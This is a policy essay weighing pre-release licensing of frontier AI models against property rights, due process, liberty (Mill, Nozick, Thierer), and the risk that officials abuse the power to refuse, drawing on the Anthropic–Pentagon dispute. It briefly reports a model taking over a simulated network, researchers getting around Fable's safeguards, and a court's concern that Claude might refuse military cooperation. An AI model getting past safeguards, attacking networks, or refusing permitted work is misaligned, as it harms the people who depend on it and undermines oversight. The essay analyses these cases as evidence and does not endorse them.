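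The statute could provide that a training license for Osprey gives Larkspur the right to complete one training run but no right to release the result. A deployment license could then give it a right to offer Osprey for a year. If officials refused the deployment license, Larkspur could still say that they had deprived it of the use of weights it already owns. If the statute requires officials to approve any model that meets clear standards, a developer that meets them has a good claim to be entitled to a license. Congress could avoid creating that entitlement by giving officials complete discretion, but a free-speech challenge would then be more likely to succeed.

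Once a developer has an entitlement, a court decides how much procedure the developer is due by weighing the importance of the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Larkspur could argue that Osprey earns $200 million a month at first and that tests of new models are often wrong. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be at fault. Mark and Scher infer that officials may have to hear a developer before revoking its license.

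They expect an exception for imminent danger. Courts have let officials seize spoiled food without a prior hearing, and a model that was helping people attack hospitals would be a stronger case for acting first. Larkspur should still get a hearing soon afterwards, because the emergency justifies only the delay.

### Montana's right to compute

Constitutional law gives Larkspur little protection against an ordinary economic regulation that follows a fair procedure and does not amount to a taking. Courts usually require only a rational connection between such a rule and a legitimate purpose. Some states have considered laws that would require much more than that.

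Montana became the first state to enact a right-to-compute law when Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on April 16, 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. In the *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the Montana Legislature found that the state constitution's protections for property and expression include a fundamental right to own and use "technological tools, including computational resources". The Act defines these resources to include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. Any state or local government restriction on their lawful use that infringes these rights must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Act expressly counts a permit as a government action, so the test could apply to a state license for AI models.

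The examples of compelling interests include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances from data centers. The list is not exhaustive, so preventing attacks on computer networks could qualify. But the definition also requires that no less restrictive measure could achieve the purpose. A Montana agency that refused to license Osprey would have to explain why filters, or limiting access to a few customers, would not be enough.

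Montana's law has a separate rule for critical infrastructure, such as power plants. If an AI system that makes consequential decisions controls all or part of such a facility, whoever uses the system must write a reasonable risk management policy after they start using it. A plan that meets federal requirements is enough. An earlier draft would have required users to be able to shut the system down. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) describes a shutdown mechanism and an annual risk review as parts of the law, but the enacted version requires neither.

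The Act may protect less than its title suggests. It covers only lawful purposes, so the state could argue that running an unlicensed model is no longer lawful. If a court accepted this, the right would protect almost nothing. The Act is also an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can amend or repeal it.

### Other states and federal law

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state lawmakers, promotes a model right-to-compute bill. In its 2026 policy guide, ALEC warns that broad licensing could keep new companies out of the market and slow software development, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) lists right-to-compute bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South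 Carolina and Virginia.

New Hampshire's bill relied on the same property and speech rights as Montana did, and also on New Hampshire's constitutional right to privacy. Legislators sent the bill for further study, and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). A proposed amendment to the state constitution, which would have been harder to repeal than a statute, also failed in 2026.

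The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would apply more directly to a dispute over AI licensing than Montana's law, because it expressly protects developing, deploying and possessing computing resources as well as using them. It would bind state agencies and local governments but not the legislature, so Ohio lawmakers could still create a licensing system. A committee approved an amended version in June 2026, but the House had not passed it by August, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page.

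None of these laws could stop Congress from licensing AI models, because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. The Montana Act also provides that it does not preempt federal law. The Act might still help a developer indirectly, since federal courts often look to state law to decide what counts as property. Larkspur could cite it if it trained Osprey in Montana and then claimed compensation from the federal government. The argument would be weak, though, because a state's promise to limit its own officials gives little reason to expect federal officials to limit themselves in the same way.

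### Did the owner ever have this right?

One reply to the property objection is that Larkspur never had the right it claims. A person who owns explosives may not store them in an apartment building, and that rule takes nothing from the owner, because owning explosives never included a right to endanger the neighbors. Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes the right-to-compute bills, makes a similar argument about indoor smoking, telling Route Fifty that "your right ends when someone else's right begins".

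This has to mean that owners may not impose a grave risk on people who have not agreed to it and could not be compensated afterwards, since a ban on imposing any risk at all would forbid driving. Publishing weights that helped strangers shut down hospitals would impose such a risk. Using Osprey inside Larkspur's own well-guarded data center might not, so the argument justifies some restrictions much better than others. It is particularly hard to apply to a hobbyist who runs a downloaded model for harmless purposes. He imposes almost no risk himself, and officials would be restricting him because of what other people might do with their copies.

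Larkspur could accept the principle but reply that explosives are known to be dangerous, while nobody has proved that Osprey is, and it has not hurt anyone. Friedman (2026), in *Freedom First*, argues that people who want to restrict freedom must show that the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored, and he rejects any system that requires approval before a model's public release. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* likewise praises the bill for focusing the government on "tangible, evidence-based threats". *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* quotes some critics of the June 2026 export controls who called them a restraint "justified by speculative risk".

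The strength of this reply depends on the evidence of danger. If Osprey took over a simulated corporate network, as Mythos Preview did, officials would have more than speculation. Their case would be weaker if they relied only on Osprey's answers to written biology questions.

Requiring proof of risk before any interference also favors an owner who keeps the evidence private. Outsiders cannot measure what Osprey can do unless Larkspur lets them test it, so the company could block the tests and then say the risk was unproven. A duty to allow testing costs the owner much less than a permanent license refusal, so less evidence is enough to justify it. Regulators would need test results from the model itself to justify a refusal that wipes out most of a $1 billion investment.

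## Would licensing deny owners the freedom to choose?

If the government barred Larkspur from releasing Osprey and paid the company the full $1.4 billion it lost, that would settle the property objection. Larkspur could still complain that officials had made a decision that belonged to the company. Money does not replace the free-will interest, which is an interest in making the decision and answering for it. An engineer who wants to publish her research or a doctor who wants to use Osprey at work can have this interest too, without owning any part of a model.

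A law that punishes harm also influences what people do, but it leaves the decision to them. Suppose 20 developers have equally capable models, and 19 would test carefully and release only safe ones, while one is reckless. A law that punishes harm would penalize only the reckless developer. A licensing law would make all 20 wait and replace 19 sound decisions with an official's judgment. Supporters of licensing reply that nobody can identify the reckless developer beforehand, and that the threat of a lawsuit may not deter it enough. The careful developers can accept both points and still object to being restricted because others can't tell who is reckless.

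### Mill on poisons and unsafe bridges

In the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill considered when the state may act before a crime is committed. He accepted that preventing crime is a proper function of government. But he thought officials were far more likely to abuse this power than the power to punish, because almost anything people legitimately do could make some offense easier and so give officials a reason to restrict it.

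Mill's main example was poison. If people bought it only to commit murder, the government could ban it. But it also has useful purposes, so a ban would stop harmless buyers along with murderers. Mill was willing to make sellers label the bottle, but he objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, which would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to get for legitimate uses. He preferred a register in which the seller recorded the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. A buyer without a prescription might also have to bring a witness. These rules would let harmless buyers get what they wanted while making it harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

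A company that hosts its model could keep a similar register. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers check customers against lists of known scammers and potential terrorists, and that they make AI-written text traceable if the police obtain a warrant. A register would work much less well for published weights, because anyone who downloads a model, unlike someone who buys arsenic, can make copies for people who are not on the register. Mill's reasoning therefore supports identity checks for hosted models better than it supports unrestricted open-weight release.

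He also argued that if a man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only possibly dangerous, the officer should warn him and let him decide. This argument supports letting users rely on Osprey for advice that might be wrong, but it does not support letting Larkspur release a model that could attack hospitals, because the patients have not chosen to take that risk.

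Mill gives sellers less protection than many opponents of licensing would like. He called trade "a social act" and thought restrictions on production were wrong only because they failed to achieve their purpose. When the government makes a product difficult to obtain, he wrote, it infringes the buyer's liberty rather than the producer's. On his view, Larkspur can complain that a license is wasteful, but it is mainly Larkspur's customers who can complain that it restricts their freedom.

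### Innocent until proven guilty?

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), the policy analyst Thierer argues that inventors should generally be free to develop and release new things without first getting officials' approval, and that society should deal with problems as they appear. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), he wrote that innovation should be "innocent until proven guilty".

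Much of Thierer's case is about consequences rather than rights. He argues that people learn from trial and error, and that a society that bases policy on worst-case scenarios will never achieve the best outcomes. He denies holding an "absolutist position". He accepts that precaution may sometimes be necessary, but says its advocates must show that its benefits exceed its costs. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he makes an exception for a technology that poses a "concrete, near-term threat".

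Mythos Preview's takeover of a simulated corporate network could arguably meet that standard, but a prediction about a model that nobody has trained could not. Thierer and a moderate supporter of licensing might therefore agree about a model that had failed a test and disagree mainly about an untested one. Thierer's rule would allow Larkspur to release the untested model, while Salvador's plan would require it to wait.

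Jones and Meier (2025), in *Rejecting AI Planning*, go further than Thierer. They wrote a model state law for the Cicero Institute, which opposes AI licensing. The law would forbid agency rules that require officials to review an AI model, its code or its training data before release. This would make it harder for officials to get the evidence that Thierer expects them to produce.

The phrase "innocent until proven guilty" comes from criminal trials. Legal scholars have also studied what happens when governments act before there is a crime to try, a subject they call preventive justice. Hulme's thesis on the subject quotes a definition by Ashworth, Zedner and Tomlin, which covers "the criminal law or criminal law-like tools" that states use to reduce the risk of future harm. Their examples include longer sentences for people whom officials expect to offend again, and crimes that consist of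 ordinarily harmless behavior. Under Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, someone who buys a map to prepare for a terrorist attack can go to prison for life.

Writers on preventive justice generally accept that the state has a duty to protect people, but they say it must also treat people as responsible agents who can still decide to obey the law. If officials lock someone up because of what he might do, he loses the chance to show that he would not have done it. They also doubt that officials can reliably tell who is dangerous.

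This criticism applies only partly to licensing. A licensing law covers every developer above a threshold without accusing any of them, so it is less insulting than a preventive detention order, which singles out one person as a likely wrongdoer. But it also restricts many more people whom nobody suspects. The criticism is stronger when breaking the licensing rules is itself a serious crime, as it would be under the Center for AI Policy's bill, because a developer could then go to prison even if the model never hurt anyone.

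### Does a company have a free-will interest?

Freedom to choose matters to people partly because their choices reflect their conscience and shape their lives. A company has no conscience, and its owners do not fully answer for what it does, because shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. If Osprey caused $100 billion of harm, Larkspur's owners could avoid paying for most of it. Larkspur would be asking for the freedom to decide without the full accountability that is supposed to come with it.

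A refusal can affect Larkspur's founders and engineers personally, because they have consciences and careers. But most employees would not have made the decision about Osprey anyway. Thierer does not base his case on companies either. He writes that the purpose is preserving benefits and freedom for citizens and consumers, not "protecting corporate profits."

An owner's interest in choosing freely is strongest when one person or a small group builds and publishes a model. These developers are also the least likely to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But nobody can train a frontier model alone, so if companies had no claim to make their own decisions, people who want to build one together would have very little freedom to do it.

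### Risks to people who never agreed

If attackers used Osprey to shut down a hospital, the patients would also lose control over what happened to them. Free will is therefore a reason for licensing as well as against it, and Larkspur cannot appeal to its own interest in free will while ignoring the patients' interest.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick believed in strong individual rights and a minimal state, so he might seem a natural ally of a developer that wants to be left alone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he considered three ways to treat an act that might violate somebody's rights:

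- forbid the act and punish it, even if it turns out to hurt nobody
- allow the act if the person compensates anyone who is actually harmed
- allow the act if the person compensates everyone who is exposed to the risk

Liability law mostly compensates people who are harmed, and Nozick explained why that may not be enough. Money may not make up for some injuries, such as death, and the person who caused them may be unable to pay. People can also fear an injury even when they know they would be compensated for it. Nozick imagined a stranger who says he may break your arm next month and will give you $2,000 if he does. You would spend the month in fear, and if he never touched you, nobody would compensate you for that fear. These reasons could all apply to a catastrophe, but none applies to Osprey making a mistake in an invoice.

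Nozick could not say how likely a harm must be before imposing the risk violates someone's rights, and he concluded that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory. A rule could forbid any risk whose probability multiplied by the size of the harm exceeds a set amount, but people who believe in natural rights have no obvious amount to choose, because they usually think that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. An opponent of licensing who appeals to Larkspur's natural right to freedom therefore also has to say how much risk other people must tolerate.

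Nozick discussed the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death because each would get the same freedom in return. Driving fits this description, and ordinary use of a chatbot may fit it too. Releasing a frontier model does not, because a few companies create the risk and everyone else bears it. The public may gain new medicines or cheaper services, and many people might think these worth the risk, but they have not had a chance to accept or reject it.

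### Pilots, surgeons and reactor operators

If the government could never require permission from someone who would have acted well, a skilled surgeon could operate without a license. Few opponents of AI licensing would accept that, so they need to explain why releasing a model is different.

The Center for Data Innovation argues that AI models are information products, closer to publishing than to drugs, which enter people's bodies. This is really the speech objection, and it does not fit a model that breaks into networks by itself. Friedman says existing law can deal with AI harms, and gives biased hiring, fraud and defamation as examples. Courts can usually identify a victim in such cases and order somebody to pay, but the examples don't show how existing law would handle a disaster that bankrupted the developer.

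Opponents have a better argument that AI licenses would be too narrow. A surgeon who has proved her competence can treat thousands of patients without asking the licensing board about each one, and a pilot's license covers many flights. Most AI proposals would require approval for each model, which would leave the developer much less to decide.

Congress could instead license the developer. Larkspur would show that it tests and secures its models properly, then release new ones on its own judgment unless it broke the rules. Mill accepted a similar system for places that sold alcohol. He would have licensed people known to be respectable and withdrawn the license if violence repeatedly broke out. But he opposed limiting the number of these places just to make drinking less convenient, because this would burden everyone on account of the few who would abuse easy access to alcohol.

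The drawback of licensing only the developer is that a new model may have an ability that none of the company's earlier models had, whereas a surgeon's hundredth appendix operation is much like the ninety-ninth. For a similar reason, the government approves each new aircraft design as well as licensing pilots. Congress could combine the two approaches by licensing developers and requiring separate approval only for models that show a new dangerous ability in tests. Larkspur would then make its own decisions about most models, as long as it could not hide a bad test result.

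### If the model proves safe

Suppose officials hold Osprey for 90 days, find nothing dangerous and approve it. Larkspur has lost $600 million, and the model would have hurt nobody. Officials may still have been right to hold it, because they had to decide before they knew the result, but this raises the question of who should pay for the loss their uncertainty caused.

Nozick considered this problem with the example of a ban on driving by people with epilepsy. Any one of them might drive for a lifetime without an accident, but nobody can tell in advance which ones would. Nozick asked why a driver who would have been harmless should "bear the full burden of our inability" to identify him. Under his proposed principle of compensation, people who make themselves safer by forbidding a risky activity must make up for the disadvantage they impose on those they forbid, for example by paying for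 the driver's taxis.

Nozick argued that the public may have a right to forbid an act only if it pays compensation. He was replying to the objection that the public either has a right to forbid the act and owes nothing, or has no such right and should stop.

Larkspur would probably get no compensation under his principle. Nozick also imagined a manufacturer who wants to use an efficient but very risky process. He asked whether the factory's neighbors must pay for the profit the manufacturer loses when they stop him, and answered, "Surely not." Almost everyone drives, so someone forbidden to drive is worse off than people normally are. The manufacturer loses only his most profitable option and can still make money in other ways, as Larkspur can by selling Heron.

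Nozick was more sympathetic to someone who loses the only way he can earn a living. A startup with no product except its own model could be in that position. Even then, his principle would require compensation only for the startup's disadvantage compared with a normal situation, not for all the profit it had expected.

He admitted that he had not worked out the details, and the result can depend on how one describes the activity. Training a model that might attack hospitals is unusual, but Larkspur could say that it sells software, as thousands of other companies do without asking permission.

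Nozick's principle also suggests a way to check whether a restriction is worthwhile. If people gain less from the added safety than the restricted person loses, they won't be willing to compensate him, and Nozick thought they should then leave him alone. Osprey's delay cost Larkspur $600 million, or less than $2 for each American. Tests certain to prevent a $100 billion disaster would be worth that cost if the disaster had at least a 0.6 percent chance of happening without them. This calculation leaves out users' losses, and the probability would be very hard to estimate.

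The government could pay part of the developer's costs, such as testing, whenever it approves a model. That would give officials a reason to avoid unnecessary holds and would help small developers. But voters might object to paying some of the world's richest companies for a delay those companies could afford.

### Users who have to wait

The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026 also kept ordinary users waiting, though nobody had accused them of anything. In a post that the Center for American Progress quotes, Sam Altman promised to make GPT-5.6 generally available "as fast as we can".

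A delay can affect some people and firms much more than others. A researcher cannot check Larkspur's safety claims if only approved partners have access to Osprey. A small firm may have built its whole product on one model, as Legion did with Fable 5. Licensing could also raise prices if developers pass on the cost. Mill thought that raising a product's price amounts to prohibiting it for people who can no longer afford it. Jones and Meier argue that small and medium-sized firms struggle most with complicated rules. A compute threshold would spare most of these firms from applying for a license, but not from the delays and higher prices.

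Anderljung and Hazell warned in 2023 that a restriction on what AI can do may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had already refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Withholding a model completely is much less selective than a filter. If a million people want to use Osprey and 100 of them would attack computer networks, a hold stops 9,999 harmless users for every attacker. Identity checks might exclude many attackers and let most other people in. But if a single attacker could shut down a hospital system, officials might still have a good reason to delay everyone for a few weeks.

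A staged release lets some people start sooner, but it can leave other customers behind, which doesn't happen when nobody can use the model. If 200 organizations get Osprey early, their competitors may lose business, which is closer to the kind of disadvantage that concerned Nozick. Lutnick's June 12 order would have put foreign engineers behind their American colleagues in the same way if Anthropic had not switched the models off for everyone. A government could make staged release fairer by publishing its criteria and letting any user apply for early access.

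Users have an especially strong claim to choose for themselves when they are the only people at risk. In 2013 the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop marketing the health information in its $99 genetic test, a case Thierer mentions. Its customers wanted to learn about their own bodies, and Mill would probably have recommended a warning label. A licensing rule that covered only grave harm to others would not restrict this kind of choice. Officials would restrict it if they refused to approve Osprey because some adults might follow its bad medical advice.

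Enforcement may affect people who never need a license. Thierer has warned that stopping unlicensed developers would require "Orwellian" surveillance, according to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*. That seems exaggerated as long as officials need to watch only a limited number of large data centers. If training became much cheaper, they would have to monitor many more people or accept that some developers would ignore the rule.

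### Economic liberty in court

American judges once protected business freedom much more strongly than they do now. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with the freedom to make contracts. The Court abandoned that approach in the 1930s and now leaves most economic choices to elected legislatures. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), it upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The justices thought the rule might often be needless, but they required only that legislators could have had a reason for it.

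Substantive due process is the doctrine that covers claims that a law violates a basic liberty, however fair its procedure. Mark and Scher conclude that AI regulations will not raise a problem under this doctrine. Preventing attacks on hospitals is a legitimate purpose, and testing models is a rational way to pursue it, so Larkspur would almost certainly lose if it relied only on its freedom to do business. It would need to show that the license restricted speech, took property or followed an unfair procedure.

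The freedom to choose therefore matters more to legislators and voters than to judges. Judges defer on economic questions because they think elected officials should weigh a law's burdens, including those on people who would have acted responsibly. A court that upholds a licensing law decides only that Congress may enact it, so the ruling doesn't show that Congress gave enough weight to people's freedom.

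## Could officials abuse the power to refuse?

An official who can keep a model off the market to prevent harm could also use that power to punish a company or change its model's answers. Officials might also protect large firms from competitors or monitor the people who build and use AI. Critics on the left and the libertarian right share these fears, and the fear of punishment has already reached the courts in a dispute over military contracts.

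### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding. In fall 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

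On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

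On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that let officials exclude suppliers from government contracts. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these laws, a 2025 order against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which reached different conclusions.

| Action | Ruling | Main reason |
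|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | Unlawful (California, August 27) | Retaliation for public criticism |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | Unlawful (California, August 27) | Retaliation, and no law authorized so broad a ban |
| Designation under a 2010 defense law | Unlawful (California, August 27) | Retaliation, and Anthropic did not fit the law's definition |
| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain law | Lawful (Washington, September 25) | The law's definition is broader, and the government's concern was reasonable |

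In California, Judge Rita Lin relied heavily on the government's own statements. The government's justification was a four-page memo dated March 2, in which Under Secretary Emil Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin found that email hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic for criticizing the department.

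The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government on the other designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, while the 2018 law covers "any person". The majority therefore did not require hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought officials could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during a military operation, partly because the model had refused to answer some researchers' questions at another agency. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under both laws.

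Different wording explains only part of the disagreement. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a major reason for the government's actions, whereas the appeals court found that the company's designation resulted only from its refusal to accept a contract term. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the court to agree to it. In the meantime, Lin's permanent injunction and the designation under the 2018 law both remain in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

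### What if the Pentagon could have blocked the release?

The designations affected sales to the government and its contractors, not the public's access to Claude. Castro argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Center for Data Innovation, May 2026) that the dispute would have been very different if officials could have held up all of Anthropic's commercial releases. The Commerce Department's order the following month showed how officials could do something close to that.

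Even a developer that eventually won in court could lose a great deal. Six months passed between Trump's order and Lin's final ruling. If officials kept Osprey, Larkspur's hypothetical model, off the market for that long, Larkspur would lose $1.05 billion of the $1.5 billion in revenue it expected.

A court can suspend an order sooner, but a developer can't count on it. Judge Lin temporarily blocked some of the government's actions early in the case. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, citing an active military conflict and the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A licensing agency could make the same argument about almost any model it considered dangerous.

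No court has decided whether the June export controls were also retaliation. The earlier dispute makes the suspicion reasonable, but Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and officials restricted OpenAI's next model too. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treated Anthropic more harshly than they would have treated a company they liked.

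### Changing what a model says

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology it opposes. The order covers government purchases and advises officials to hesitate to regulate models sold privately. A developer can therefore still sell other customers a model the administration considers woke, though a developer that wants government contracts may decide to change its model for all customers.

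A licensing agency could make the same preferences a condition of release. The Center for American Progress says it is "easy to imagine" the administration secretly making unconstitutional demands about a model's content, but gives no example of officials doing so. China's assessments show that a government can make political content part of a release decision. An American agency that openly imposed such a condition would probably lose in court, so a private demand is the greater danger.

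Officials have already influenced what one model will answer, although not on politics. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a filter that also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Londoño (2026) adds in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* that Fable now sends more requests to weaker models. Anthropic was responding to a security problem, but users could not know how much of the change the government had wanted.

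Either party could be tempted to abuse this power. An administration worried about false vaccine claims could call them a safety problem as easily as another could call a model's answers about race untruthful. Refusing a license on either ground would be harder to justify if licensing covered only network attacks and weapons.

### Helping large firms

The press licensing that Parliament let lapse in 1695 had also protected a monopoly, and economists have long warned that established firms can turn regulation to their advantage. Castro, for example, fears that AI companies would compete on "regulatory positioning" instead of technical merit. Waiting is also harder on smaller companies. Larkspur's idle data center cost $112 million when it trained Heron. That is about two days' revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, but more than six months' revenue for one that earns $200 million.

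A high compute threshold would exempt most small developers, so licensing would most disadvantage a new company trying to catch up with the leaders. Industry experts are likely to run many of the tests, and they may have worked for the leaders or hope to. Companies can also use the process against each other. Amazon, whose researchers reported Fable's weakness, sells its own AI models but is also a major investor in Anthropic, so its motives are hard to judge.

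Early access creates another opportunity for favoritism. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. Officials could give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or they could approve a company in which the president's family had invested and delay its competitor. According to some reports, however, officials approved the first users of GPT-5.6 one by one, and they have never published the criteria.

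The events of 2026 are mixed evidence on whether licensing protects large firms. Officials restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, and leaks suggest that the August review exempts open-source models. But large companies have seen the unpublished rules, which gives them an advantage.

### Watching developers and users

To enforce a license, officials need to find large training runs, check what developers report and sometimes learn how people use a model. President Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump later revoked, used the Defense Production Act to require continuing reports on training, security and test results. Officials had previously used the Act's power to demand information mostly for one-time industry surveys, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo written while Biden's order was in force. In 1992 President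 George H.W. Bush objected that even peacetime surveys would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers.

Monitoring users would be more intrusive. People ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their politics, and a license that requires developers to watch for misuse could give officials a reason to demand those conversations. Under the June export order, Anthropic would have had to find out every user's nationality to keep the models on for Americans. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic argued that AI makes new kinds of mass surveillance possible under laws that Congress wrote before such surveillance was feasible. An agency with millions of chat records could use a model to read them all.

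The military's version of Claude is monitored in a more limited way. It gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the requests. A license could similarly let a developer keep its customers' records and report only serious incidents. But the developer would still hold private conversations, and the government could ask for them. None of the critics' examples shows officials using AI safety reports to spy on the public, so this remains a fear about what they could do under a license.

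### What has Congress authorized?

A law that defines the danger that justifies refusing a license limits the reasons officials can give and lets a judge check them. Under the major questions doctrine, Congress must clearly authorize an agency's most important decisions, and this probably applies to AI licensing. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject the Environmental Protection Agency's claim that it could make power companies shift away from coal.

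In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court also ended a forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, unless Congress has left the choice to the agency. If a court ruled on a case like Legion's, the Commerce Department could not win just by showing that its definition of "export" was reasonable.

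These rulings may protect developers less when officials cite national security. According to Steptoe, that is why the appeals court in Washington read unclear language in the government's favor. The word "any" in the 2018 law also had a large practical effect, because it let officials exclude a company that neither court thought was trying to sabotage the military. If Congress let an agency refuse any model that "may pose a risk", a developer could be in the same position.

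Officials already have some relevant powers, though probably not enough for a full licensing system. The legal memo lists the Defense Production Act and export controls among the most promising, along with emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer-protection law.

The Defense Production Act could in theory let a president reserve scarce chips for developers that meet safety conditions, but no president has used its power to allocate goods since the Cold War. The Act also protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out voluntary agreements that the president has approved. Developers could use such an agreement to slow down together, which might be good for safety, or to set terms that newcomers can't meet.

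Export controls made Anthropic withdraw two models. But they generally do not cover software its developer has already published, so they offer little control over open weights.

### Is a formal license safer than informal pressure?

Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes an "FDA for AI", which he expects would punish disfavored companies and help established ones. Yet he thinks the White House's informal system may be worse, because a regulator acting under a statute has to give technical reasons and let companies appeal. The Center for American Progress reaches a similar conclusion from the left. It wants Congress to let a president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the restriction.

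This is a good argument for replacing the current system, but a license could also strengthen officials who act in bad faith. Lin struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors partly because no statute authorized it. A licensing law would supply that authority, and a judge would then have to look for an improper motive behind a formally valid refusal. Michael made such a motive easier to find by complaining about the press in his memo, but a more careful official would write only about safety.

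Another reply is that companies will control access to powerful models if the government does not. Anthropic chose the first organizations to use Mythos, and those it left out had no right to appeal. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" has some merit when a few companies lead the field. If all of them refused a customer, that customer might have to use a much weaker model.

When a company refuses a customer, the customer can usually go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that his department had many other vendors. But the government can keep a model off the whole market and threaten prosecution. In October 2026, Londoño argued in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that limits on the government's power to punish AI companies were as urgent as limits on the companies. A law could include both kinds of limits, restricting what developers may release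 and what officials may demand.

### Limits that Congress could write

| Abuse | Rules that would help | What officials or companies could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing a critic | Refusals only for dangers named in the statute, with published reasons and a quick appeal | Officials could use contracts, tax audits or other investigations instead |
| Changing what a model says | No tests of political opinions, and every condition in writing | Developers could change their models to avoid trouble |
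| Favoring large firms | The same deadlines for everyone, help with testing costs, and public criteria for early access | Large firms could afford to wait longer and would know more officials |
| Watching users | Records stay with the developer, and officials need a warrant to see them | A developer could hand over records voluntarily unless the law forbids it |

Congress should also specify what happens when officials ignore a safeguard. The 2018 law required the Defense Department to follow certain steps before excluding Anthropic. The department skipped them, and the appeals court called this a harmless error. A licensing law could instead invalidate a refusal if officials skip a required step, with a short exception for emergencies.

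The power to refuse would also be harder to abuse if the people deciding on licenses did not answer to the president's political staff. Choosing judges at random, as the Center for AI Policy proposes, would make it harder to arrange a refusal in advance. However, someone still has to appoint the judges and pay for the testers, and a president could choose loyal people or leave the office without enough staff to meet its deadlines.

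A congressional vote to overturn a restriction would help only if members were willing to oppose the president. The Center for American Progress doubts that the current Congress will hold hearings, because members may fear upsetting the administration. Courts are more independent, but they can act only when somebody brings a case. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation but negotiated over the June export controls, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 without a public legal fight. A developer that expects to need approval for its next model has a strong reason to accept an unlawful demand about its current one rather than challenge it in court.

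## How do the objections weigh against early intervention?

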